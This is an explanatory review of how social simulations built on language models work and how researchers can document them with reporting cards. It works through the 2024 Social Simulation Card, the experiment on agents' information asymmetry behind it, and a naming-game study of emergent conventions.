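# Reporting cards for social simulations built on language models

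## What a language-model social simulation is and what its readers need to know

A social simulation is a computer model in which simulated people act and affect one another. Researchers use these models to study how individual decisions produce collective patterns, such as a market price or a divided electorate. For decades, programmers wrote the simulated people's behaviour by hand. Many researchers now generate it with a language model, which is trained on text to continue or answer the text it is given. Each simulated person, called an agent, consists of a language model plus the instructions, persona and memory that the researchers give it. The persona is the text that specifies whom the agent plays.

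The literature is already large. For their review, *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) searched one database for work published since 2023 and found 1,258 separate records. The systems they describe range from Generative Agents, a sandbox town with 25 inhabitants, to AgentSociety, which simulates urban life with more than 10,000.

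The results of such a simulation depend on many small decisions that a chart of the outcome does not show. A reporting card is a short structured document in which researchers record how they built a simulation, what it is for, how they measured it, what ethical risks it carries and where its results stop holding. It resembles several older formats. A model card briefly describes a trained model's uses, performance and limits. A datasheet describes how a dataset was created, what it contains and how others may use it. A checklist gives authors items to confirm or fill in, so that their paper includes everything expected of it.

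### How text becomes behaviour

A prompt is the text given to a language model to produce one reply. The model keeps nothing between replies, so the program that runs the simulation has to assemble a full prompt each time from the instructions (the rules of the situation and the required form of the answer), the persona, whatever the agent should remember, and a description of the present moment. The program then parses the model's reply, extracting an action it can carry out, such as setting a price or casting a vote. The action changes the simulated world, and the change is included in other agents' prompts.

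The ingredients of a simulation can be simple. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. One version of the persona begins, "You are a strategic participant focused on maximizing your long-term payoff". The memory contains only the record of earlier rounds, which the program writes as either a table or sentences.

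Longer simulations produce more history than a prompt can usefully hold. Many programs therefore keep an agent's observations in a store outside the model and, as Taillandier and colleagues describe, copy into the prompt only those that score well on relevance, recency or importance. Some also store the model's summaries of recent events. However, similarity of wording is a poor guide to what matters, and an agent can lose track of a promise because nothing in the current scene resembles it.

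In an invented example, Ana is selling an old chair for $100 and Ben wants to buy it. Ana's prompt includes an instruction not to go below $78, and Ben's includes a limit of $80. Neither figure appears in the other agent's prompt. This lack of access to one another's goals and secrets is called information asymmetry. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar scene, with an antique chair at $100 and a buyer whose private goal is to pay $80.

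Ben moves first. The program assembles a prompt from Ben's persona, the limit of $80, Ana's asking price and a request for an offer. The model replies that Ben could pay 75 if the cushion comes with the chair, and otherwise 80. A human seller would understand this at once, but a parser that takes the first number records an offer of $75, and one that takes the last number records $80. If Ana's next prompt includes only the recorded offer, Ana will probably refuse $75, which is below the floor, and probably accept $80. The personas, the model and Ben's reply are the same in both cases, so the choice of parser alone may determine whether the simulation ends in a sale.

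Researchers can avoid this problem by making agents reply in a fixed format that allows only one number. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, treat the choice between free dialogue and structured replies as a basic design decision. Free dialogue can express almost any social act, but a single utterance may mix narration, intention and action, so it is hard to tell whether something happened or was only talked about. A structured reply is clear, but it has no place for the cushion.

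When a reply doesn't fit any expected format, the program of Ye and colleagues asks the model once more and, if the second reply is also unreadable, records "defect". This rule is defensible, but it biases the results toward defection, so a version of the prompt that caused more unreadable replies would make the agents look less cooperative.

Such choices arise at other stages besides parsing. In Li and Tao's formal description, each step of a simulation first determines what every agent can observe and then which agents may act. The active agents choose their actions, and the program updates each agent's beliefs and memories, then the world. With two people and a chair, the first two stages only determine who speaks first. In a simulated social network, they include the feed that determines which posts each agent sees, and the feed may affect the outcome more than anything in the personas.

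### Chance, settings and versions

If the same program runs again with the same prompts, Ana and Ben may reach a different outcome. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible token, converts the scores into probabilities and makes a weighted random choice, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. The temperature setting controls how strongly the choice favours the highest score. A token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose Ana's counter-offer will be either 90 or 85, and the score for 90 is higher by one. At a temperature of 1, the model produces 90 about 73% of the time. At 0.3, the usual setting in the study by Ye and colleagues, it produces 90 about 97% of the time.

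A model's output can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, where the top token should always be chosen. Computers round intermediate results, so a long sum comes out slightly different when the order of the additions changes. Providers process requests from many customers together in batches, and the software may change the order of additions when the batch size changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request is in. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit is enough to swap their ranking, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). In a conversation, a swap that makes Ana say 85 instead of 90 also changes every later prompt.

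Researchers cannot set the temperature on some of the newest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the setting whenever a model reasons before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra offers no way to turn reasoning off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* likewise instructs developers to leave temperature out and choose an effort level, which governs how deeply the model thinks. The default is high on Claude Fable 5.2 and medium on Claude Opus 5.5, so a researcher who swaps one for the other and leaves the effort setting blank changes both the model and the effort level. A card that has a line for temperature therefore needs a line for effort as well.

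A run is one complete execution of a simulation, from the first prompt to the last action. A single run cannot show what usually happens, since the chair may sell for $79 in one run and Ben may walk away in the next. Ye and colleagues made 30 runs of each condition and used the run as their unit of analysis. This is the right unit because the ten choices within a game depend on one another and so are not ten separate observations. Li and Tao complain that much of the literature instead presents a few selected transcripts and rarely measures how much runs differ. Part of the reason is the cost of calling a model at least once for each agent's every decision. Taillandier and colleagues point out that researchers may have to choose between richer agents and more runs.

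Repeated runs also measure only the random variation within one set-up. They cannot show whether a different wording of Ben's persona would have changed the average price, and small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a model writes.

Readers also need to know the exact model version, because a family name can cover several. Ye and colleagues list "DeepSeek" as one of four model families, and a footnote specifies DeepSeek-V3.2 for one experiment and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the other. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a model ID refers to a fixed version for as long as the ID exists, but the convenience aliases for some earlier models carry no such guarantee. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gave notice on November 23, 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire from the company's programming interface on January 22, 2027. Requests to a retired model fail, so from that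 day nobody can repeat a simulation with that model through the interface. Researchers who use a model with downloadable weights can keep a copy.

### Three purposes

Researchers build these simulations to study people, to test or train language models, or to rehearse policies. A good result means something different in each case.

When the aim is to study people, Ana and Ben stand in for human bargainers, so the simulation is only as good as their resemblance to real people. In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the method is promising. They use "social simulation" broadly, to include models that answer a survey alone, whereas Ye and colleagues reserve the term for agents that interact. In one test they cite, on 70 experiments with samples representative of the US population, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average treatment effects after an adjustment for measurement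 error. Anthis and colleagues also cite a game in which language models failed to match people. Each player names a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more if the number is exactly one below the opponent's. Language models almost always answered 19 or 20, while people's answers varied far more, with a median of 17. The two findings concern different tasks, but they suggest that a model can get an average right and still miss how much people differ, which matters a lot in bargaining. Anthis and colleagues recommend the method for pilot and exploratory studies for now.

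A simulation can also be used to study the language model itself. Researchers then ask whether the agent playing Ben gets the chair for $80 or less, and it may not matter whether a human buyer would have haggled the same way. Zhou and colleagues mention both measuring models' social skills and producing training data for chatbots. Using the dialogues as training data adds a risk, since a later model may learn their flaws.

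Rehearsing a policy means trying it on a simulated population first. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) list content moderation, platform design and public health among the uses. They ask for the strongest evidence for this kind of simulation, because readers may take a simulated effect for a forecast. For example, an online marketplace might be considering a rule that sellers must publish the lowest price they would accept. A researcher could add the rule to the simulation and compare the average price with and without it. The easy way to tell the agents about the rule is to put it in every prompt, but then every seller knows of it from the start. In a real marketplace, many sellers would never open the notice. Li and Tao consider it a common fault of policy simulations to treat available information as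 information that people have taken in.

Researchers disagree about how far the method can go. Taillandier and colleagues see clear value in educational games and training exercises and accept exploratory work under certain conditions, but they hold that precise quantitative forecasts from unconstrained language models currently have no methodological support. Anthis and colleagues expect wider use as models improve. The method's potential depends largely on whether its weaknesses come from current models or from next-token prediction itself, a question Taillandier and colleagues leave open.

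### What changed from rule-based models

In the older kind of agent-based model, the researcher writes behaviour as rules or equations. Ye and colleagues used a few such agents as opponents for their language models. One of them, Tit-for-Tat, has only one rule, which is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the other player's last move.

A rule-based Ana might start at $100 and come down by $5 a round, never going below $78, while a rule-based Ben starts at $60 and goes up by $5 a round, never above $80. They meet at $80 in the fifth round every time. Anyone can read the rules, change the step from $5 to $10 and see the result, and an ordinary computer can run a great many variants. But these rules give neither of them a way to bring up the cushion or take offence.

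Agents built on a language model can respond to nearly anything, but much of what drives them lies in the model's parameters, where nobody can read it as a rule. Rule-based models also had problems, including results that other teams could not replicate and quite different rules that can produce the same overall pattern. Taillandier and colleagues argue that language models make this last problem worse, because a researcher can no longer inspect the competing rules and eliminate the bad ones. Li and Tao argue that leaving out explicit rules only moves the assumptions into the prompts and the turn order, where they are harder to find. This is their reply to the worry that explicit rules would bring back the rigidity of rule-based models.

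Some researchers combine the two. The language model proposes an action and ordinary code checks whether it is possible, so Ben cannot spend money he does not have. The check keeps the accounts accurate, but it gives no evidence that a real buyer would have made the offer.

### Questions to answer before trusting a result

A reader who knows how these simulations work can ask the following questions about any of them. A good card should make the answers easy to find.

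- What is the result meant to support: an idea worth exploring, an explanation of why something happens, or a decision about policy?
- Which exact model played the agents, on what dates and with what settings, and where is the full text of the prompts and personas?
- What could each agent know about the others, and who decided the order in which they acted?
- How did the program turn replies into actions? How many replies did it fail to read, and what did it record in their place?
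- How many runs were there, and how widely did they differ?
- What did the researchers compare the behaviour with? Human data, a score for reaching a goal and a simple rule-based agent are all possible answers, and they support different conclusions. If the comparison relied on someone's impression of the transcripts, fluent writing may have earned credit that the decisions did not deserve.
- Whom does the simulation portray, and could it misrepresent them? Taillandier and colleagues warn that groups with little presence in English-language text are especially likely to come out as copies of the model's default person.
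- Which design choices did the researchers vary, which results survived, and which assumptions did nobody test?

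## The Social Simulation Card of 2024 and the experiment behind it

Zhou and colleagues published the Social Simulation Card in 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. The card is a one-page template, inspired by model cards, for recording some of the information that readers of a simulation need. It came out of an experiment on information asymmetry, in which the researchers gave language models the same characters and goals in three different ways. The models looked much more socially capable in one than in another.

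### Three ways to produce one conversation

The experiment runs on Sotopia, a framework for simulating and scoring conversations between two characters. Sotopia supplies 40 characters and 90 scenarios. Each scenario has a shared situation, such as two strangers meeting at a party, and a private goal for each character. At each turn, a character can speak, make a gesture, perform an action, do nothing or leave.

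In SCRIPT mode, one language model receives both characters' profiles, goals and secrets, and writes the entire conversation in a single reply. In AGENTS mode, each character has its own prompt and its own calls to the model, and the two take turns. Each prompt lists the partner's goal as "Unknown". MINDREADERS mode also has two separate agents, but each one's prompt includes the partner's goal and secrets.

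The sale of Ana's chair shows how the modes differ. In SCRIPT, one model has both Ana's floor of $78 and Ben's limit of $80 in its prompt, so it can write a sale at $79. In AGENTS, the two have to find that narrow overlap by making offers. In MINDREADERS, each has the other's figure, so both know a deal is possible, but Ben can now hold out for $78 and Ana for $80.

The middle mode, MINDREADERS, is useful because SCRIPT and AGENTS differ both in how much information the model has and in whether one author or two write the conversation. MINDREADERS changes almost only the information. Its printed prompt still includes a sentence from AGENTS stating that the character's goal is visible to that character alone, which is false in this mode. Each agent therefore sees its partner's goal but is told that its own is secret.

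### What the goal scores show

Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, a model with downloadable weights. They used five pairs of characters for each scenario, for a total of 450 simulations per model in each mode. GPT-4 served as the model judge, a language model that scores a simulation's output. It rated how far the characters had reached their goals on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers repeated the comparison with characters who had names but no background.

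| Model and characters | AGENTS | MINDREADERS | SCRIPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, full profiles | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| GPT-3.5, names only | 6.94 | 7.64 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, full profiles | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, names only | 7.34 | 8.03 | 8.48 |

AGENTS has the lowest score in every row and SCRIPT the highest. For GPT-3.5 with full profiles, the gap between them is 1.49 points. Giving the agents each other's goals and secrets closes 0.50 points of it, and having one model write both parts closes the remaining 0.99. For Mixtral with full profiles, sharing the same information closes 0.81 of a 0.91-point gap. Hiding this information lowers both models' scores, but it accounts for about a third of the gap for GPT-3.5 and nearly all of it for Mixtral.

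The experiment used ninety scenarios with five pairs each, and each pair had one conversation per scenario. The averages are probably fairly steady, but the design doesn't show how much a given pair's result would change on a second run.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the results depended on the type of scenario. In a cooperative task, where two strangers try to discover a mutual friend, MINDREADERS scored about as well as SCRIPT, and both beat AGENTS. In a competitive task, where a buyer and a seller haggle over an item, MINDREADERS did significantly worse than SCRIPT. The agents in MINDREADERS knew the other side's target price, but they still had to settle who would give way.

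### Easy deals and lucky guesses

GPT-4 also judged whether each bargaining conversation ended in a sale. Buyer and seller reached a deal in 94% of SCRIPT conversations and 30% of AGENTS conversations, where the separate agents tended to leave once a deal looked unlikely.

Some of this difference may come from the prompts. The AGENTS prompt lists acceptable reasons to leave, including discomfort, boredom and lost patience, while the SCRIPT prompt only explains how to write down a departure. MINDREADERS has the same list as AGENTS, so the instruction could also explain part of its poor results in the haggling. Giving all three modes the same wording about leaving would test this. An agreement rate of 94% looks suspiciously high, but 30% could be too low. The experiment compares the modes only with each other, so it would also help to know how often human buyers and sellers agree in these scenarios.

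The conversations about mutual friends are cleaner evidence of a shortcut. In the printed example, Donovan and Benjamin each have a list of five friends, and only Jacob is on both. The scripted Donovan makes a little small talk and then asks whether Benjamin knows Jacob. To measure how common this was, Zhou and colleagues recorded where the mutual friend's name first came up, on a scale from 0 at the start of the conversation to 1 at the end. The average was 0.13 in SCRIPT and 0.39 in AGENTS, or roughly the third and eighth turns of a 20-turn conversation. Two real strangers could not guess the right name so early so often.

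### Naturalness and the attempt to teach it

Nine graduate students also read pairs of transcripts, one from SCRIPT and one from AGENTS, and picked the one that sounded more like two people in that scenario. They chose SCRIPT more often, and the difference was statistically significant. The separate agents were long-winded and repetitive, and asking them to be brief did not reliably help. Detailed instructions with examples of casual speech worked for GPT-4 in nearly all cases but not for every other model.

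Long-windedness is still a problem in later systems. *SafeTalkCoach* (2026), which simulates parents and teenagers talking about health, reports naturalness scores from a model judge of 2.98 to 3.00 for most of the systems it compares, and 2.74 for one whose simulated parents talk at great length.

If SCRIPT conversations are smoother and more successful, they might make good training material. Zhou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 (training it further on new examples). They wrote 269 new scenarios, had GPT-3.5 generate scripts for five pairs of characters in each, and kept the 1,252 conversations that GPT-4 could score. They then ran the fine-tuned model in AGENTS mode, where it no longer had access to the partner's goal.

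The overall goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, still short of the 8.44 for SCRIPT. Turns became much shorter, at about 15 words, compared with about 28 for GPT-3.5 in MINDREADERS. The researchers found the style of MINDREADERS similar to that of AGENTS. The students no longer showed a significant preference for SCRIPT (p = 0.07), but with only 30 judgements per comparison, that is weak evidence that the two were equally natural.

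The fine-tuned agents had also picked up habits that don't work without full information. They closed 93% of their sales, up from 30%, and the researchers suspect they had learned to be agreeable and not to negotiate. In one printed example of the search for a mutual friend, the fine-tuned Donovan uses the scripted strategy of naming a person at once, but without the knowledge that made it succeed. He asks about Chris and then about Demetrius, neither of whom Benjamin knows.

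The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on which task fine-tuning improved more. The main text describes a relatively large improvement in the competitive task and barely any in the cooperative one. In an appendix table, however, the fine-tuned model's goal score rises from 5.86 to 9.78 in the cooperative task and falls from 6.00 to 2.73 in the competitive one. Readers would need to check the original data before citing the experiment on which kind of task benefits from fine-tuning.

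### Newer models and the same problem

GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are long out of date, so their scores are of historical interest. The closest re-test, *Resonant Minds* (Shangguan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and placed 50 new characters in Sotopia's 90 scenarios. Agents with access only to their own profile and goal scored 6.54 for goal completion, compared with 8.87 in a condition with access to both sides' information. This gap of 2.33 points is wider than GPT-3.5's, though the characters and evaluation set-up are different.

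This is not an exact repetition. The full-information condition is called "Script", but it is described as a dialogue agent that receives both profiles and goals, so it may be closer to MINDREADERS. The small margins of error come from scoring the same dialogues three times, so they reflect the judge's inconsistency but not the variation between dialogues.

The 22 people who rated a sample of these dialogues saw much less difference in goal achievement. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave 3.82 to the full-information condition and 3.76 to the ordinary agents, so the advantage in reaching goals may depend on who is judging. The advantage in how the dialogues sound seems solid, since the raters found the full-information dialogues more fluent and believable and gave them 40.5% of the votes for best dialogue, against 23.5% for the ordinary agents.

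With full information, the model also made the mistake of giving characters knowledge they should not have had. In one of the dialogues that Shangguan and colleagues print, Kai mentions only "a personal situation", and Chen answers that family comes first. Kai had not mentioned family, but the model had that fact in its prompt and used it in Chen's reply.

Researchers have had some success with agents that write down a guess about the partner's hidden beliefs and wishes before replying. The main system in *Resonant Minds* does this and scored 7.92, recovering more than half of the gap while leaking fewer secrets. It also generates several replies and has GPT-4o choose among them, partly for their strategic value, so the guess about the partner does not account for all of the improvement. *Social World Models* (2025) reports more mixed results on 100 difficult Sotopia conversations with newer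 models, including o3 and GPT-4.1. Adding a prediction of the partner's state helped most combinations of models, but some stayed about the same or got worse.

YS, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOTOPIA-TOM*, moved to groups of three to five agents in 160 workplace scenarios, where each agent has facts to share, facts to find out and secrets to keep. GPT-5 did best of six models, with 62% on a score that combines sharing the right facts, asking the right colleague, speed and protecting secrets. The score is a geometric mean, so one very low part pulls down the whole, and 62% does not mean that GPT-5 handled 62% of the scenarios correctly, though it still leaves plenty of room for improvement. None of these studies runs all three of the 2024 modes on a current frontier model, so it is unclear how large the gap would be today.

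### The mode that was missing from Generative Agents

Readers can allow for these effects only if researchers report the mode, which they often don't. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Generative Agents, the sandbox town that Park and colleagues presented in 2023. Park's team did not state in their paper whether one model wrote both sides of a conversation or each inhabitant spoke separately, so Zhou's team had to check the code.

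They found that the answer had changed over time. The original code called the function agent_chat_v1, which works much like SCRIPT. In the version they print, that line is disabled and the next one calls agent_chat_v2. Someone who downloads a later copy of the code could therefore misunderstand how the earlier conversations were generated. One line in the paper stating the code version would have prevented this.

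The omission matters a lot for this kind of work. Zhou and colleagues recommend AGENTS over SCRIPT when sociological realism is the priority, and they give the town as their example. They accept that other modes may suit other purposes, but they ask researchers to state how much information the agents can access, justify the choice and try more than one arrangement.

### The card's fields for simulation details

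The card has five headings. The first, Simulation Details, has eight fields. The useful entries below describe the AGENTS condition of the 2024 experiment, as far as the paper's details allow.

| Field | A useless entry | A useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Single or multi-agent simulation | "Multi-agent" | Two agents, each with a separate prompt and separate calls to the model, who take turns |
| Information asymmetry among agents | "Agents have private goals" | A list of every item in each agent's prompt, with a note of which items the partner also has |
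| Agent type | "LLM-based" | Prompted model without fine-tuning: gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 at temperature 0.7 |
| Modalities | "Multimodal communication" | Text only; gestures and physical actions appear as written descriptions |
| Humans in the loop | "Human evaluation" | Nobody takes part in the conversations; nine graduate students compare finished transcripts |
| Simulation platform | "Sotopia" | The Sotopia library, with its release number and a list of the changes made for this study |
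| Targeted domain | "Social interaction" | 90 scenarios in English, including bargaining and finding a mutual friend; none about cooking or assembling furniture together |
| Other features | "Memory and rich profiles" | Profiles with age, job, personality and a secret; nothing carries over from one conversation to the next |

The entry for single or multi-agent simulation can be ambiguous, because a SCRIPT conversation has two characters and could easily be described as "multi-agent". Counting prompts and calls removes the ambiguity. Naming the platform is also not enough, because two studies on the same platform may have measured different things. *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025), for example, describes a version of Sotopia whose default model-judged scores researchers can replace with their own.

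The card suggests "finetuned LLM", "rule-based" and "prompt-based" as agent types. The first needs more detail, because in the fine-tuning experiment an agent trained on SCRIPT conversations sold the item about three times as often as the same model without that training. A card that leaves out the training material omits the most likely explanation for the result.

#### Information asymmetry

The experiment justifies this field best, but even the paper that introduced it shows how easily an entry can go wrong. According to the main text, an agent in AGENTS mode has access only to its own character's information. The example prompt for Donovan withholds Benjamin's goal but includes Benjamin's job, personality and secret, which is that he comes from a rich oil family and has rejected the fortune. Perhaps the researchers made a mistake when they copied the example into the appendix, or perhaps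 the agents did have each other's secrets. "Asymmetric" would be a correct entry in both cases, so the field needs a list of what each agent can see.

For larger groups, the list must also cover communication during the simulation. The original Sotopia program shows each message to everyone present. This is harmless with two participants, but with three or more it exposes every private remark. YS and colleagues added direct messages visible only to named recipients. Their scenarios also specify what each agent knows at the start, which facts it may share and whether publicly or privately, what it should have learned by the end, and what it must never learn. A card could record all of this in a small grid with a row for each fact and a column for each agent.

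#### Modalities

The card suggests three values for modalities: text, speech and vision. One of these words is seldom enough, because a simulation can contain pictures and sound that never reach the model choosing the next action. In *Resonant Minds*, the characters have synthetic voices and faces and appear to talk on video. A separate model converts each clip into a transcript, an emotion and a description of the face, and GPT-4o chooses the reply from that text. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Read the Room?*, measured how much such a conversion can matter. They built 240 scenarios from the first season of the television series *Friends*, each with a group picture and portraits that can change with the characters' moods, and tested seven models on them. In one condition, the agent described the pictures in writing and then reasoned from its description. In the other, it worked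 directly from the pictures. On the task of adjusting to what the others said and how they looked, the models averaged 49.6 out of 100 with descriptions and 31.2 without them. On the other three tasks, the two conditions differed by less than two points. Agents with no pictures did worse than both groups at adjusting to others. "Text and vision" would be an accurate entry for both conditions, even though their scores for adjusting to others differed by 18 points. A useful entry states what each agent receives, which model converts it and into what, and what the agent sends back. It also distinguishes still pictures from video, since a still cannot show someone looking away.

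The entry should also state where the pictures came from. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation in Generative Agent Social Simulations*, Vera, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) gave five simulated partygoers plans illustrated with photographs. A program found the photographs by keyword search, and people then checked them. The agents accepted 45% of unsafe actions when a misleading picture accompanied them. Swapping the photographs could therefore change the agents' behaviour even if the wording of the prompts stayed the same.

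### Intended use and metrics

Intended Use has two fields, one for the primary use and one for other potential uses. "Research on social behaviour" is too vague a primary use to rule anything out. A more specific entry for the 2024 experiment could have been "comparing how language models perform with and without access to a partner's goals". The second field is more useful if it separates uses that researchers have tested from uses they have only imagined, rather than listing everything they can think of. For example, Zhou and colleagues tested training chatbots on SCRIPT conversations and found it inadequate, and a later team would benefit from reading that on the card.

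The Metrics section has three fields and a reminder to choose measures that reflect the intended use. The first field is for fidelity metrics, which measure how closely simulated behaviour matches human behaviour. An entry that says only "The dialogues were realistic" is not useful. A useful entry gives the question, the judges, the number of judgements and the human data used for comparison. The result can depend on who judges. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's conversations an average believability of 9.35 out of 10 in both AGENTS and SCRIPT modes, while the graduate students clearly preferred SCRIPT. But the students were comparing one simulated conversation with another, so their votes don't measure how close either came to a real one.

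Goal metrics measure how far agents achieve the goals they were given. An entry should state the mode, because the same model that scored 8.44 out of 10 in one mode scored 6.95 when its agents could not see each other's goals. It should also include the judge's exact version, the number of runs and how much the scores varied between them. A high score can mean that the simulated partner was too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated customers with real ones in tests of customer-service software. The software succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers had their own prompts and private information, as in AGENTS mode, but they volunteered everything relevant and put up with errors. It would be sensible to report how difficult the partner was alongside the goal score.

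The third field is for adherence to social norms and safety guidelines. "No harmful content observed" doesn't specify who looked or for what. YS and colleagues provide a better example. They define a critical violation as revealing a restricted fact in public or to someone who must not have it, and they count every occurrence. GPT-4o's violation rate was 9.9% with an ordinary prompt and 2.7% when the agents first reasoned about what the others believed. These figures are informative because the rule is explicit and another team could apply it.

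### Ethical considerations and caveats

The last two headings have nothing beneath them, so a researcher in a hurry could write "none" under one and "results may not generalise" under the other.

Wan and colleagues show what the ethics entry could contain, although they wrote theirs in an ordinary paper. Because the actors in *Friends* are real people and the footage is under copyright, they do not redistribute episodes or original frames without permission, and they label the generated portraits as synthetic. They also rule out using the benchmark to infer real people's emotions or to make clinical, legal or workplace decisions. For simulations of whole populations, *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) sets conditions that would easily become fields: whether the people portrayed took part in the work, how the simulation treats marginalised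 groups and who is accountable for its use.

The limitations section for the 2024 experiment has good caveats scattered through it. All the scenarios are in English and have only two characters, who take turns and cannot interrupt each other. GPT-4 scores how well the characters reach their goals. Caveats are most helpful when they name the conclusion they limit, so under Recommendations the researchers could have added that nobody should take the success of SCRIPT conversations as evidence of how well a model bargains.

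### Gaps in the card and its uptake

The card's main strength is its separate line for information asymmetry, which its creators had shown to affect results and others had failed to report. It is also short enough to complete in an afternoon.

The card, however, has no field for the exact model version, the prompts, the temperature or the number of runs, so a researcher could complete every line and still leave the reader unable to repeat the simulation. The paper itself reports the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the temperatures, an example prompt for each mode and the number of simulations. The researchers evidently considered these details worth reporting but did not include them in the card. Two years later, *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) reviewed 28 published simulations and found none that fully specified its main call to a language model.

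The card also appeared blank, in an appendix. Zhou and colleagues had all the material for a completed example in the same paper but did not provide one, so later researchers had no example showing how much detail is enough. Each team must decide for itself whether to write "Agents have private goals" or give a full list of who can see what.

A search of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no paper that had completed the 2024 template. A team may have stored a completed card with its code, where the search could easily have missed it. But even the card's creators do not seem to use it regularly. *HAICOSYSTEM* (2024), a later simulation paper with the same first author, lists appendices on its framework, evaluation, data and experiments, but no simulation card. The Audit Card that Ye and colleagues proposed in 2026 is a new form with its own fields for recording robustness audits.

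## How agents should be described, shown by a naming game

"Prompt-based" is one of the agent types suggested in the 2024 card, and it would be a correct entry for most of the simulations discussed so far. A reader learns from it that someone wrote instructions for a language model, but not what the instructions were or what the program did with the replies. A naming game is a good way to see how much these details matter, because its agents are about as simple as possible. They have no persona, hold no conversation, and only choose a letter.

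### Twenty-four agents and two letters

In a naming game, players meet in pairs and try to choose the same word as their partner, without conferring as a group. Researchers use the game to study how groups form conventions, which are arbitrary habits that the whole group shares, such as shaking hands. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with populations of language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025.

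Each population has 24 agents, all running on the same model. At every step, the program draws two of them at random and prompts each to choose a name from a short list of letters. Both agents gain 100 points if their letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt includes both players' choices and the resulting points from its last five interactions. The prompt describes a game between Player 1 and Player 2 and never mentions a population, so an agent isn't instructed to help the whole group agree.

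With ten letters to choose from, populations of all four models settled on a single letter. The researchers then cut the list to two letters, Q and M, and compared an agent's first choice with the letter its population ended up using.

| Model | First moves that were M | Runs that settled on M, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 50.8% | 40 |
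| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 50.1% | 36 |

Agents with an empty memory chose the two letters about equally often, but M was the final choice in most populations. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias and conclude that a group can have a preference that doesn't show up in tests of its individual members. The evidence is strong for the three Llama models but weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the split was 26 to 14. A fair coin tossed 40 times would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

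The preference comes from how agents react to their histories. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 the memories it was most likely to have in its first three interactions. After a match it nearly always repeated the letter (99.4%), and after a mismatch it nearly always switched (97.3%). Neither habit favours M, but the reaction to two mismatches in a row does. An agent that played M against Q, switched to Q and then met an M went back to M 84.8% of the time, while an agent with the mirror-image history went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. By the third interaction, the overall chance of choosing M was 56.3%, and each new match on M made the next one more likely.

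The individual agents therefore had a preference, but it depended on memory, so a test with an empty memory could not detect it. A card should describe the agents as "unbiased on the first move" rather than "individually unbiased", which a reader could easily take to mean that they treated Q and M alike throughout.

### Did the models already know the game?

Data leakage occurs when a model's training data includes the material that researchers later use to test it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that leakage could explain these results. The models' training data presumably includes writing about coordination games, so the models may be reproducing what players are known to do.

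To check, they showed the rules of the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and knew to repeat a successful choice. They were less reliable at predicting that the players would converge, though many did predict it. GPT-4.1 answered all three questions correctly without identifying the naming game specifically.

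Barrie and Törnberg also object to a rule in the study's code. After a match, an agent keeps only the matching word, so the rule itself makes later matches on that word more likely. In the original paper, Flint Ashery and colleagues describe this rule only for the theoretical version of the game, whose agents follow fixed rules. They describe the language models' prompt as containing the full list of names and the recent history. Their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the rule as a standard part of the game but does not explain how it applies to an agent whose memory is text. The rule may have made little difference, since Llama 3.1 repeated successful letters almost every time with both letters still available. But one sentence on how the program updates an agent's memory would have made clear how the rule applied to the language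 models.

Flint Ashery and colleagues address leakage by pointing out that the models misunderstood the situation. When asked whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, every model answered one opponent in all five repetitions. Advice suited to a game with one opponent would hinder agreement here, because if every agent stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would stick to different letters and the population might never agree.

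Their second argument comes from experiments in which a few agents always played the letter the others had not agreed on. In a population of 48 Llama 3 agents that had agreed on Q, one such stubborn agent was enough to convert everyone to M, but converting a population from M to Q took six. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any stubborn agents. A model that was simply following the textbook would have kept to the established letter.

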